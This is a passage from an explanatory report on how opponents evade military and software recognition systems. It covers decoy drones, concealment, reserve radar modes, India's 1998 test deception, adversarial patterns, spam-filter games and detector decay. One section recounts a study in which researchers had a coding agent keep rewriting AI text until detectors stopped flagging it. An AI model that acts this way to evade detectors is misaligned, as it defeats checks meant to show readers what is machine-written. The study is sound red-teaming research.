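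Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, names two main types of decoy, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Foam and wood reflect radar poorly, so both types carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that sends radar waves back towards their source. Litnarovych and Frolova, in *Inside Russia's Parodiya Decoy Drone*, show such lenses in wreckage recovered by Ukraine. The lens bends radio waves more strongly near its centre than at its edge, which brings an incoming wave to a focus on the far side. A metal cap there reflects the wave back the way it came. For an ideal lens of radius R and a radar of wavelength λ, the apparent size of the target, called its radar cross-section, is

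σ = 4π³R⁴ / λ²

A spherical lens 20 centimetres across would produce an echo equivalent to about 14 square metres on a radar with a 3-centimetre wavelength, but only 1.2 square metres at 10 centimetres. A small, cheap lens can therefore make a foam drone look much larger to a radar, although the effect varies greatly with the radar's wavelength.

Ukraine's defenders can't tell the decoys from armed drones in time. Colonel Yurii Ihnat, an air force spokesman, told the Associated Press that each drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. A soldier who shot one down learned only after it fell that it held rags and foam. The decoys deceived people and radars in these accounts, which don't mention any recognition software. The decoys' effect on such software is unmeasured.

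Maurin puts the price of a decoy below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker. If the defender instead uses a Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that costs about $2,500, the decoy costs four times as much as the interceptor. But the decoy may still distract the defender while armed drones get through.

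The decoys' share of attacks also seems to have fallen. Maurin cites media reports of 50%. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Gerberas, Parodiyas and ordinary Shaheds together made up only about 40%. Jet Shaheds fly much faster than ordinary ones, so a slow decoy probably can't pass for a jet Shahed on a radar that measures speed.

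Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys. Despite this commercial interest, he argues that a false signature may work only during a "window of first exposure". Once the other side has confirmed examples of the fake, it can use them to train the system to label the signature as false. Maurin presents this as a hypothesis that battlefield results haven't demonstrated. He also expects a decoy that fails to fool the software to use up some of the other side's analyst time or computing capacity, but this is untested too.

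The hypothesis makes sense for the Gerbera, because each wreck lets Ukraine go back to the radar recording of that flight and label it "decoy". But labels help only if the recordings differ. If armed drones and decoys produce exactly the same data x, Bayes' rule gives

p(armed | x) = p(armed)

If decoys match real targets in everything the sensor measures, and there are equal numbers of each, the software will be right only half the time on average, however many wrecks people label. To do better, it needs a sensor that measures something the decoys don't copy. The decoy builders can then copy that feature too, at a higher price.

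### New routines and hiding places

An opponent can also leave its equipment unchanged and alter where and when anyone can see it. Suppose a satellite looks at a launcher's base four times a day at times its crew can't predict. If the launcher spends eight hours a day in the open, the chance that at least one image catches it there is

1 − (16/24)⁴ = 80%

If the equipment comes out for only one hour, the chance that the satellite photographs it is 16%. A crew that knows the satellite's schedule can bring that chance close to zero. The detector may still have 95% recall on the images it receives, but most of them now show an empty yard.

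A new hiding place also changes the background, for example when a launcher moves from its concrete pad into woodland. As in Shaya's radar experiment, a changed background can hurt recognition even when the vehicle is in plain view.

The main drawback of hiding or moving equipment is that it can then do less. A launcher that stays in a shed 23 hours a day is harder to find but also less ready to fire. Russia's bombers are an extreme example. After the strikes of June 2025, Russia moved most of its remaining bombers to bases in the Far East, chiefly one about 8,000 kilometres from the war zone. The Insider's *Caught in the "Spiderweb"* (2025) estimates that a Tu-95MS mission from there takes about 23 hours of flying, compared with four or five before. Using an old hourly cost for another bomber, the Tu-160, it puts the cost per mission at nearly $500,000, compared with $80,000 to $100,000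 before.

Russia moved the bombers out of reach of drones, but satellites could still photograph them at their new bases. The move therefore shows the burden of changing a routine but does not measure the effect on recognition. Such a change can protect equipment for as long as the owner can sustain it, unless observers work out the new habits and look in the right place at the right time.

### Wartime reserve modes

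An opponent can prepare years ahead to change the radio signals that a recognition system receives. A radar can be detected whenever it transmits, so other countries record its signals in peacetime and store their characteristics in a library, including the frequency, the pulse length and the interval between pulses. An aircraft's warning system compares each signal it receives with the library to identify the radar that sent it.

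A wartime reserve mode is a way of operating a radar or other system that its owner keeps unused until war, so that opponents can't record it. The mode may use a different frequency, pulse interval or type of modulation (how information or structure is put onto the signal). Fountain and Humbert, in *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar and EW Systems*, a paper from a company that sells signal recorders, explain that a fixed library has no match or countermeasure for such a mode. They think it extremely unlikely that anyone will observe many of these modes outside a real conflict.

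Suppose the library lists a missile radar at 9.3 gigahertz with a pulse every 400 microseconds. In war, the radar switches to 9.6 gigahertz and a pulse every 300 microseconds. The warning system might report an unknown signal, or it might choose the nearest entry, perhaps a harmless ship's radar. Casterline, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (2022) that matching a signal to a library assumes someone has observed it before. They add that a neural network trained only to classify has a similar limit, since it can output only the labels in its training data.

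Designers can't choose these settings freely. To measure distance without ambiguity, a simple radar needs each echo to return before the next pulse leaves, which limits its range to

speed of light × pulse interval / 2

A radar that sends a pulse every 400 microseconds can measure range unambiguously out to 60 kilometres, and one that sends a pulse every 300 microseconds can do so out to 45. A reserve mode may therefore make the radar less useful, and its crews can't practise with it openly. Casterline and colleagues note that radars are moving from fixed analogue electronics to programmable digital ones, which should make extra modes easier to add.

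Each use of a reserve mode in war gives the opponent a chance to record it, so its owner has reason to save it for a moment that matters. Because these modes are secret, there is little public evidence on how well they work or how soon opponents catch up. Casterline and colleagues write that engineers could once capture and characterise new signals at a manageable pace, but that adaptive radars must now be recognised at machine speed.

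### New equipment

New equipment can change every feature at once, including shape, speed, heat and radio signals. It also takes the most money and time, and opponents usually adopt it for reasons unrelated to recognition. Since late summer 2026, Russia has launched thousands of jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones at Ukraine. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026), Ukraine intercepted about 55% of them in September and at least 80% by early December. UNN reported 77% for the last full week of November.

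These figures suggest that a new weapon's early advantage can shrink within months. But they measure interception, and a fast drone can escape even after the defenders have correctly identified it. There are no published figures on how well Ukrainian software recognised the new drones.

Iraq's secret uranium programme shows how human analysts can miss a technology they aren't expecting. During the 1980s Iraq built machines called calutrons to separate uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, from the far more common uranium-238. A calutron gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field. The lighter atoms follow a slightly tighter curve, so the two kinds land in different collectors. With equal charge and accelerating voltage, the radius of the curve grows with the square root of the mass:

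√(238 / 235) ≈ 1.006

A calutron sends uranium ions through a magnetic field, where the paths of the two main isotopes differ in radius by about 0.6%. That is enough to separate them, but the process is slow and needs huge magnets and a great deal of electricity. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then turned to more efficient methods and published much of the technology. Western analysts in the 1980s didn't expect a country to revive it, and paid more attention to signs of other methods, such as purchases for gas centrifuges.

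Iraq also made its plants hard to interpret. The inspector David Kay's *Denial and Deception Practices of WMD Proliferators* (1995) describes a large calutron site at Tarmiya that had no security fence of its own and drew its power through buried cables. An analyst could see the buildings from above but not the features that would normally suggest a uranium plant.

The scale of the failure became clear only after the Gulf War. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993), an official American study, records that the target list included two nuclear sites when the air campaign began in January 1991. United Nations inspectors later found more than 20 sites linked to the weapons programme. In June 1991 a team led by Kay photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a site near Fallujah, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the calutron programme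 the following month.

Calutrons were new to Iraq, but anyone could read about them in a library. The analysts therefore had more information than a recognition system has about a weapon absent from its training set. They still missed the programme for most of a decade because they were looking for a different kind of plant.

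## How does an opponent choose a change, and does the contest ever settle?

Western analysts overlooked Iraq's calutrons largely because they expected a different method of enriching uranium. An opponent who finds out what analysts or their software look for can deliberately cause a similar mistake by changing what it does. Whether the opponent makes the change depends on how much money and effort it takes and how much protection it gives.

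### Learning what the other side looks for

An opponent can learn most easily from its own losses. Suppose an army sends 20 plain trucks and 20 striped ones down the same roads, and drones destroy 10 of the plain trucks but only 4 of the striped ones. This suggests that the stripes help, but if the paint had no effect and the drones had picked their 14 targets at random, the striped trucks would still have done at least this well about 5% of the time. With five trucks of each kind, the army would learn almost nothing. Even if the difference were clear, the army wouldn't know whether the paint had fooled software or a human operator.

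Opponents can learn about the system more directly from leaks and captured equipment. A drone that carries its own recognition software may crash largely intact, and if engineers can copy the software, they can test paint schemes against it at leisure. Leaked training images would also help them find its blind spots.

Governments also reveal information when they act on intelligence. In late 1995, American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's north-western desert. The pictures were hard to interpret. Emails released by the National Security Archive (2013), which publishes declassified documents, show officials puzzling over cables that seemed to change shape from day to day, perhaps because the camera angle had changed. That December the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed the Indian prime minister's principal secretary a satellite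 photograph of the site and warned against a test, and India held off.

In 1998 a new Indian government prepared to test again and hid the work much better. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) argues that the 1995 meeting had taught Indian officials which signs American analysts relied on, such as the movement of vehicles and test equipment. Crews worked at night and returned heavy machines to their usual parking spots by dawn. They hid signs of the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and local plants. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues so that they would look like maintenance staff from above. People on the range used code words, such as "Taj Mahal" for a shaft.

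India also tried to draw the satellites elsewhere. At a missile range more than a thousand miles away, it prepared to test a small anti-aircraft missile but brought in extra equipment to make the activity look like preparations for a much more important ballistic missile test. On 11 May 1998 it set off three nuclear devices at Pokhran and took the United States completely by surprise.

Analysts watched Pokhran for changes, so the crews there had to make each day's picture look like the last one, but they didn't have to make the site look empty. A bulldozer in its usual place would not trigger change-detection software either.

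It is less clear how much of this success India owed to the photograph. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report written for Congress three months after the tests, says only that the protest "may have" given India insight into American collection. An official review led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that the agencies also collected far more imagery than they could read, which left "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". According to the National Security Archive, satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Its *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006) adds that India's retreat in 1995 may have helped convince analysts that India would not test this time. Concealment, the imagery backlog and the analysts' wrong expectation all seem to have contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much each one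 mattered.

The 1995 warning may have been worthwhile, because many observers credit it with stopping that test. The United States may have gained more than two years in exchange for a harder job in 1998. Armies face the same trade-off whenever they strike a target their software has found, because the strike shows surviving crews that their hiding place or disguise didn't work.

### What is knowledge of the software worth?

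India learned what people looked for, while *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, measured what an attacker gains by knowing how a machine works. They trained a simple classifier to sort small pictures into ten everyday classes, with 73% accuracy. They then played attackers who knew different amounts about the classifier, altering the pictures in ways designed to fool it.

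An attacker with complete knowledge cut accuracy from 73% to 8%, slightly worse than guessing. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training images, and practised on a substitute they had built themselves, cut it to 18%. Attackers with partial knowledge got results in between. Most of the damage (55 of the 65 percentage points) therefore required no inside information. Secrecy still helps, since it forces the attacker to collect data and build a substitute, but it protected the classifier very little in this experiment. Zhang and colleagues caution that the model and the pictures were simple and that results will vary.

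These attackers could also alter every pixel of the image, whereas an army can usually alter only its own vehicle. In a second experiment, the researchers put printed patterns on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. They had full knowledge of the three detectors, and their patterns had cut detection almost to zero in a purely digital trial. Outdoors, the patterns disrupted detection only below roughly 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve them from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a pattern meant for distant sensors would have to be at least the size of a football field.

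They also point out that a moving vehicle has to fool the software over and over. If a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second, the software would still identify the vehicle on average every

1 / (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds

This is probably too optimistic for the defender. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so failures will tend to come in long runs, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer than 3.3 seconds at a time.

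Zhang and colleagues conclude that crafted perturbations meant to hide objects threaten American military systems less than academic research implies, because ordinary concealment is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. An experiment with sound supports this. Software that recognises people by their voices was right 82% of the time on clean recordings and 70% of the time after a sophisticated crafted attack. Two cruder methods, which needed no knowledge of the software, reduced its accuracy further. Adding static brought it down to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate and quality, which discards some of the sound, brought it down to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, since the crafted attack was designed to fool software that transcribes speech, not software that identifies speakers.

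Nets and sheds work against human analysts as well as recognition models, and they don't stop working just because the developers replace the model.

### When does a change pay?

A crew that knows several ways to disguise a truck still has to decide whether any of them is worth the trouble. A change pays if

(chance of loss before − chance of loss after) × value protected > cost of the change

Spending $200 on paint for a $100,000 truck is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the truck by more than 0.2 percentage points (200 / 100,000 = 0.2%), for example from 5% to 4.7%. The reduction needed is even smaller when the value of the cargo and the lives of the crew are included.

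The army doesn't need to be confident that the paint works. Suppose a commander thinks it will either do nothing or lower the chance of loss by 4 percentage points, which would save $4,000 per truck on average. If the paint costs $200 per truck, it is worth trying when the chance that it works exceeds 200 / 4,000, or 5%. A sensible commander could therefore order zebra stripes for every truck while expecting them to fail, so the stripes on Russian trucks are poor evidence that anyone had measured an effect.

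The paint also doesn't have to work for long. If drones destroy 5% of trucks a month and stripes lower this to 4%, each striped truck saves the army $1,000 a month on average, and the paint pays for itself in six days. The army profits if developers take longer than that to retrain their software.

Expensive changes have to pass the same test. The opponent must also count any missions that equipment misses while hidden, and a disguise that attracts human attention may raise the chance of loss. A change can also stop helping once the other side responds. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a radar detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32. After they retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56. The reflectors then gave the vehicle's owner almost no benefit, and they still showed up as bright spots that might prompt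 someone to look more closely.

Developers of recognition systems can use the inequality too. If they reduce the benefit of a $200 paint job to 0.1 percentage points, the army has no financial reason to buy the paint, even if evasion is still possible.

### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

Email filters have faced deliberate evasion for decades, and spam is much easier to study than missile launchers. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the contest in three steps as a game, meaning that each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

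In the first step, the developers train a filter on ordinary mail, as if nobody were trying to fool it. The filter gives every word a score based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail:

score of a word = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Words such as "free" raise the total, and words typical of genuine mail lower it.

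Next the spammer, who knows the filter, looks for the cheapest set of changes that would bring each blocked message below the threshold. If a message is 5 points over and several innocent words would each lower its total by 2, adding three of them is enough. If each added word costs one unit and getting the message through is worth 20, the spammer spends 3 units to gain 20. When even the cheapest disguise costs more than the message is worth, the spammer sends it unchanged. The truck's owner applied the same cost test.

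In the last step, the developers work out what the spammer will do and build that into the filter. For each incoming message x′, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages x that a spammer would have turned into x′:

P(x′ after tampering | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

A message that looks innocent by itself becomes suspicious if it is exactly what a spammer would produce as an easy disguise. The sum also includes x′ itself if the spammer would have sent it unaltered.

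Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking genuine mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. Once the spammer could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine mail. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

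The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the developers knowing which changes the spammer can make and what each one costs, and on the spammer behaving as they predict. Real opponents are less well informed and less predictable. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, so they studied how much an attacker can learn about it. They showed that for simple filters that add up word scores, an attacker can efficiently learn enough to evade them. Perfect knowledge may therefore be a fair approximation when an attacker can send as many test messages as it likes, but crews under a satellite have no such way to test the system.

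Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with both sides updating each time, and it never settled. The filter's performance alternated between two levels because spammers kept adding and dropping the same words. They began by adding the most innocent words, which then became common in spam. The next filter learned to treat these words as suspicious, so spammers dropped them. The words then became innocent again, and two rounds later spammers had returned to them.

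### Committing first and keeping the opponent guessing

Developers who release a detector and leave it unchanged are committed to that design, and the opponent can take its time responding. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before choosing its own.

An invented example shows what the leader loses. Suppose the developers have two models but only enough computing power to run one on each image. Model A works well on launchers with new paint, and model B on launchers under nets. The opponent has time either to repaint a launcher or to cover it with a net. The table shows recall in each case.

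| | Painted launchers | Netted launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 80% |

If the developers always run model A, the opponent will use nets and recall will be 30%. If they always run model B, the opponent will use paint and recall will be 40%. But they can also let a computer choose at random for each image, with a 40% chance of model A and a 60% chance of model B. Then recall is

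painted: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%
netted: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 80% = 60%

Recall is now 60% whatever the opponent does. This holds even if the opponent knows the probabilities, as long as it can't predict which model will process a particular image. Running both models on every image would raise recall to at least 90% on painted launchers and 80% on netted ones, but it would double the computing and add false alarms. Randomising makes sense for developers who can't accept the extra computing or false alarms.

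*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) found that randomising is necessary in a much more general game, in which both sides choose at the same time. The attacker picks a behaviour that brings some reward, and is penalised if the defender detects it. The defender wants to catch attackers without too many false alarms about ordinary users.

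An attacker can evade a fixed rule by staying just within it. If an email provider blocks every account that sends 100 messages a day, a spammer will send 99. If the limit varies unpredictably between 20 and 100, every message after the nineteenth carries some risk. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender should switch at random among a small number of such thresholds, set according to how much each behaviour would benefit the attacker. The attacker's best response is to imitate ordinary users, but only in the behaviours that benefit the attacker most. They note that Dalvi and colleagues' main analysis let each side adapt only once, whereas they look for choices that neither side would have reason to change, however often it reconsidered.

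### The advantage of moving last

Randomising limits what a follower can exploit, but the developers have still moved first, so a follower with enough time may find a change that defeats every model in the set. The developers would do better if they could wait for the opponent's change and then adjust.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested this with detectors of AI-written text. These detectors usually learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing, then stay fixed until the next release. Meanwhile, someone who wants to pass off AI text as human can keep rewriting it until the detector no longer flags it.

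The researchers simulated three rounds using abstracts of scientific papers. In each round, the developers released a detector trained on all the AI text from earlier rounds. The evader then had Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, try out instructions for rewriting AI text until the results passed as human. In the first round, the researchers also attacked Pangram, a leading commercial detector. It recognised 96% of ordinary AI-written abstracts but only 27% of the rewritten ones.

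Retraining the detector after each round didn't stop the evasion. The coding agent needed more attempts to beat the later detectors, but it succeeded every time. In the last round, the detector had been trained on the agent's earlier evasion methods and still caught only 49.2% of the AI text.

The researchers compared this with a detector that kept learning after release (test-time adaptation). It received known human writing and a batch of new, unlabelled texts that included some of the latest rewrites. It looked for a boundary that accepted the known human writing and rejected as much of the batch as possible. This works because texts rewritten with the same instructions resemble one another, so they are detectable as a group even though a single one might pass as human. In the last round, this detector caught 99% of the AI text.

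It didn't achieve this by flagging everything. Ren and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts passed. It was 94.4% for the adapting detector and 69.3% for the fixed one. The share of human texts passed was therefore

adapting: 2 × 94.4% − 99% = 89.8%
fixed: 2 × 69.3% − 49.2% = 89.4%

Both detectors wrongly flagged about one in ten human-written texts. That would be far too many for accusing students of cheating, but the detectors judged single sentences and should do better on longer texts.

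In the experiment, the order of moves mattered more than the method. While the researchers kept the batch of unlabelled texts unchanged, the adapting detector was as vulnerable to the evader as a fixed detector. The adapting detector recovered only when it had the last move, which meant receiving a new batch that contained the evader's rewrites.

This result won't easily apply to missile launchers. A text detector may receive thousands of similar rewrites in a day, while a satellite may photograph a new type of launcher only twice in a month, which gives the software few similar examples to learn from. The evader also had an unusual advantage because it received the detector's output after every attempt. An army usually has to infer whether its vehicles were recognized from which ones survive.

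### How quickly do fielded detectors decay?

To measure how years of evasion affect detectors of malicious software and email, researchers train a detector on old examples and test it, unchanged, on newer ones. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) used more than a million Android apps, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used about 859,000. *Moirae* (2026) also tested detectors on Android apps, and *AURA* (2026) tested one on email. Most results in these papers are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a detector finds most of the malicious items and raises few false alarms.

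| Target | Score at the start | Later scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware, trained on 2013–14 | F1 of 97.5 | 59.5 in 2016–17; 47.2 in 2018–25 | Haque and colleagues |
| Android malware, trained on early years | F1 of 91.6 | 40.3 in nearer years; 35.7 in more distant ones | Kamol and colleagues |
| Android malware, trained on 2011–16 | 92.5% accuracy in 2017 | 61.5% in 2021 | *Moirae* |
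| Malicious email | F1 of 98.6 | above 95.3 for 2017–21; 92.5–93.9 for 2022–25 | *AURA* |

The malware detectors got much worse, mostly by missing more malicious apps. In Haque and colleagues' study, the detector that performed best initially missed 1.7% of malicious apps at the start, 50.5% in 2016–17 and 64.1% in 2018–25. Over the same period, the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so a user who judged it by false alarms alone would have thought it was improving. The miss rate is a better guide here than F1, which tends to fall when malicious apps are rarer in the test data, as they were in several of the later years.

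The decay was uneven, and results differed so much between years that the standard deviation of the miss rate in 2016–17 was about 31 percentage points. Opponents also can't have caused all of the decay. Haque and colleagues consider adaptation by malware writers the most important cause, but they also list new Android functions and changes in how ordinary developers write apps, and they don't measure how much each cause contributed.

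A detector can decay without any opponent. In one part of their study, Ren and colleagues trained a text detector on abstracts from 2010 and tested it on human-written abstracts from the following decade, whose writers had no AI detector to evade. The share it correctly recognised as human fell from 85.9% to 73.4%. This loss is serious, but much smaller and slower than those of the malware detectors. The tasks differ too much to use this gap to estimate how much opponents add to the decay.

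The email detector held up far better than the malware detectors, but its test may have been too easy. According to *AURA*, the malicious messages dated from 2015 to 2025, while the harmless ones came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, so differences between old and new writing may have helped the detector tell the two kinds apart. *PhishingHook* (2025) also found that detectors of fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain declined only slightly, but it followed them for just nine months. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, expect deceptive email to keep changing because it is often the first step of a malware attack and becomes more sophisticated as malware does.

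Some designs slowed the decay. Kamol and colleagues combined an app's code features with records of its behaviour and structure, which raised the F1 score in the most distant years from 35.7 to 47.9. That was still much lower than the score from any single data source at the start. *Moirae*, a system of AI agents that judges apps without training on old samples, kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, but its recall fell to about 77% by the end.

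These rates don't predict how long a launcher detector will last. A malware author can alter a program in minutes, run it through commercial detectors and release it only if it passes. An army has to repaint or rebuild physical objects and seldom learns whether the change fooled the detector. That should slow the decay, but developers of launcher detectors also have far fewer new examples to learn from.

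### When does the contest settle?

A contest has settled when neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the example of paint and nets, this happens when the developers run model A on 40% of images and the opponent paints half of its launchers and covers the other half with nets. Both models then find 60% of the launchers, so the developers can't gain by switching, and neither can the opponent. The opponent may still change the disguise on individual launchers from week to week, but the proportions stay the same.

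If neither side randomises, the same example never settles. If the developers run only model A, the opponent switches to nets. The developers then switch to model B, the opponent goes back to paint, and model A becomes the better choice again. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) proved that a broad class of such games always has a stable outcome if both sides can randomise, but may have none if each must stick to a single choice.

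In their game, the attacker picks a way of behaving, and disguises can be more demanding than natural behaviour. The defender makes several observations before deciding whether an attacker is present. Under some further assumptions, the defender's errors shrink exponentially as observations accumulate, at the same rate as if the attacker had chosen its least demanding behaviour. If each look at a launcher had an independent 50% chance of missing it, for instance, ten looks would all miss it only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). But the looks have to be independent. Ten photographs of a launcher in the same unfamiliar paint may fail for the same reason, in which case the tenth adds almost nothing to the first.

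The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't copy normal behaviour exactly. If it can, the contest may settle in the opponent's favour. Ren and colleagues state the limit for any detector that has to tell two kinds of input apart:

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, as with a perfect decoy. When TV is 0.2, no detector can exceed 60% accuracy, however often its developers retrain it. Ren and colleagues warn that AI writing may one day become indistinguishable from human writing.

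The contest can settle on better terms for the defender if the opponent runs out of cheap changes. Suppose an opponent has five cheap paint schemes, and the developers add each one to the training set as it appears. If the retrained detector works on all the old schemes as well as the new one, then after five rounds the opponent must pay for nets, decoys or new vehicles. It will stop when the next change would cost more than it saves. For this to work, developers must keep their old examples. In the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues, each new model learned only from the latest round of mail, which allowed old tricks to work again.

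All these results assume a known list of possible changes with known costs. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable outcome exists in a simple case where every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but noted that finding it requires complete knowledge of the probabilities, which neither side will have in practice. They also expected that people would always have to intervene, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable. When an opponent invents a new kind of decoy or fields a new drone, the list gets longer and the old outcome may no longer be stable.

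In the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers kept inventing radar and radio devices and ways to defeat them, so neither side could rely on a device for long. Zhang and colleagues conclude that speed mattered most, both in recognising that the enemy had defeated a device and in getting a replacement into use.

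## What does a recognition system do with equipment it has never seen?

Most classifiers can't label a vehicle as unknown, so they give a new vehicle the name of one they already know. Detectors may not report it. An army can respond sooner to a new enemy vehicle if its software flags it as unknown.

### Why a new vehicle gets an old name

A closed-set classifier picks from a fixed list of known classes. It computes one score per class for each image, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With scores z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

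p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The probabilities a classifier gives its classes always add up to 1, so it can't assign any to "none of these". Suppose a classifier's only classes are launcher, tank and truck. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Scores (launcher, tank, truck) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar launcher | 9, 4, 3 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |
| New vehicle, slightly like a launcher | 2, −3, −4 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |
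| New vehicle, about equally like all three | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 40%, 33%, 27% |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The first new vehicle's launcher score is much lower than the familiar vehicle's, but its tank and truck scores are lower by the same amount, so the user sees "launcher, 99%" both times. The other new vehicle is also labeled "launcher", but with low confidence.

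A detector can also miss a new vehicle entirely, like the drone that passes by a striped truck. If every class scores below the threshold, the detector treats that part of the image as background. Developers can accidentally make this more likely by leaving vehicles unlabelled in training images. The training algorithm counts those vehicles as background, and the detector may learn to ignore others like them.

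### How new is the vehicle?

A zebra-striped KamAZ is a known type with a changed surface, so an ideal system would disregard the paint and still label it "KamAZ". Humphreys, in RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), blames the failure to do this on brittleness, meaning that models often rely on a few very specific features.

A launcher with a new missile on a new chassis is an unseen type of a familiar kind. The system's list doesn't include its name, but "launcher" may be good enough. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the collection of radar images that Shaya used, sorts its 40 vehicle types into 21 subclasses and four broad classes, so software can get a vehicle's type wrong but its class right. A broad name isn't always enough. If the new missile flies twice as far as the old one, a commander who reads the old name will keep forces within the new missile's range.

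Iraq's calutron plants were a new kind of object to the analysts who studied them. A 1980s classifier of industrial sites might have had labels for power stations and centrifuge plants, but neither label would have fit, even roughly.

Recognition software should treat a green truck and a striped one as the same, but it should distinguish an old launcher from its successor. The size of a visual change doesn't show whether it matters, because stripes may alter far more of the image than a slightly longer launch tube does. Whether a change matters depends partly on the software's list of classes. A new make of truck is just an odd-looking truck (a covariate shift) if the list has only "truck", but it is a new class (a semantic shift) if the list separates trucks by make.

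### Radar images with missing vehicles

Researchers can imitate new equipment by leaving a known type out of the training set, although a real opponent's vehicle may differ in ways that no held-out vehicle does. In a November 2026 study, Shaya ran a similar experiment with the 40 civilian vehicle types, training the network on 30 types from two viewing angles and on the other ten from only one. Shaya then tested the network at the angle missing from its training images of those ten, and repeated the experiment until every type had been among the ten.

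| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy on a type when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy when only ten types lack them | Images of missing types that get the name of one of the other 30 | Accuracy on the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% | 85.6% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% | 68.6% |

At the widest gap, the network labeled almost nine in ten images of the missing types as types it had seen from that angle. Random guessing among all 40 names would have done so 75% of the time. Adding images of the other 30 types cut recognition of the missing ones from 22.4% to 9.0%. Shaya suggests that the network learned to associate the look of the steep angle with the types it had seen from there.

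Something similar could happen if developers have only parade photographs of a new weapon but have photographs of older weapons both on parade and in the field. The system might then treat a woodland background as evidence of an older weapon.

A user would have little reason to suspect any of this, because the network does fairly well on the 30 types with complete records. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, but the published results count only the names the network gave and don't include confidence scores. The experiment was also easier than identifying truly unseen equipment, since the network had 230 images of each type with incomplete records, taken from another angle. If a type has no training images, a closed-set classifier gives it a wrong name every time.

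Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The operator knows the angle from which the radar took each image, so the software can compare it with the closest angle stored for each candidate type and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This can't reveal a type that is missing from the library, because the software compares the image only with types it already has.

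### Adding "none of these"

Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an image "unknown" when it shows something outside the classes used in training. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on telling similar classes apart, defines the task with a test set that mixes known classes with classes absent from training. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the training set, works in much the same way. Both need a novelty score for each image and a threshold above which the software applies the "unknown" label.

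The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. In the three-class example, this gives 0.6 for the vehicle that resembles all three classes, which is a useful warning. But the vehicle that slightly resembles a launcher gets 0.009, the same as the familiar launcher.

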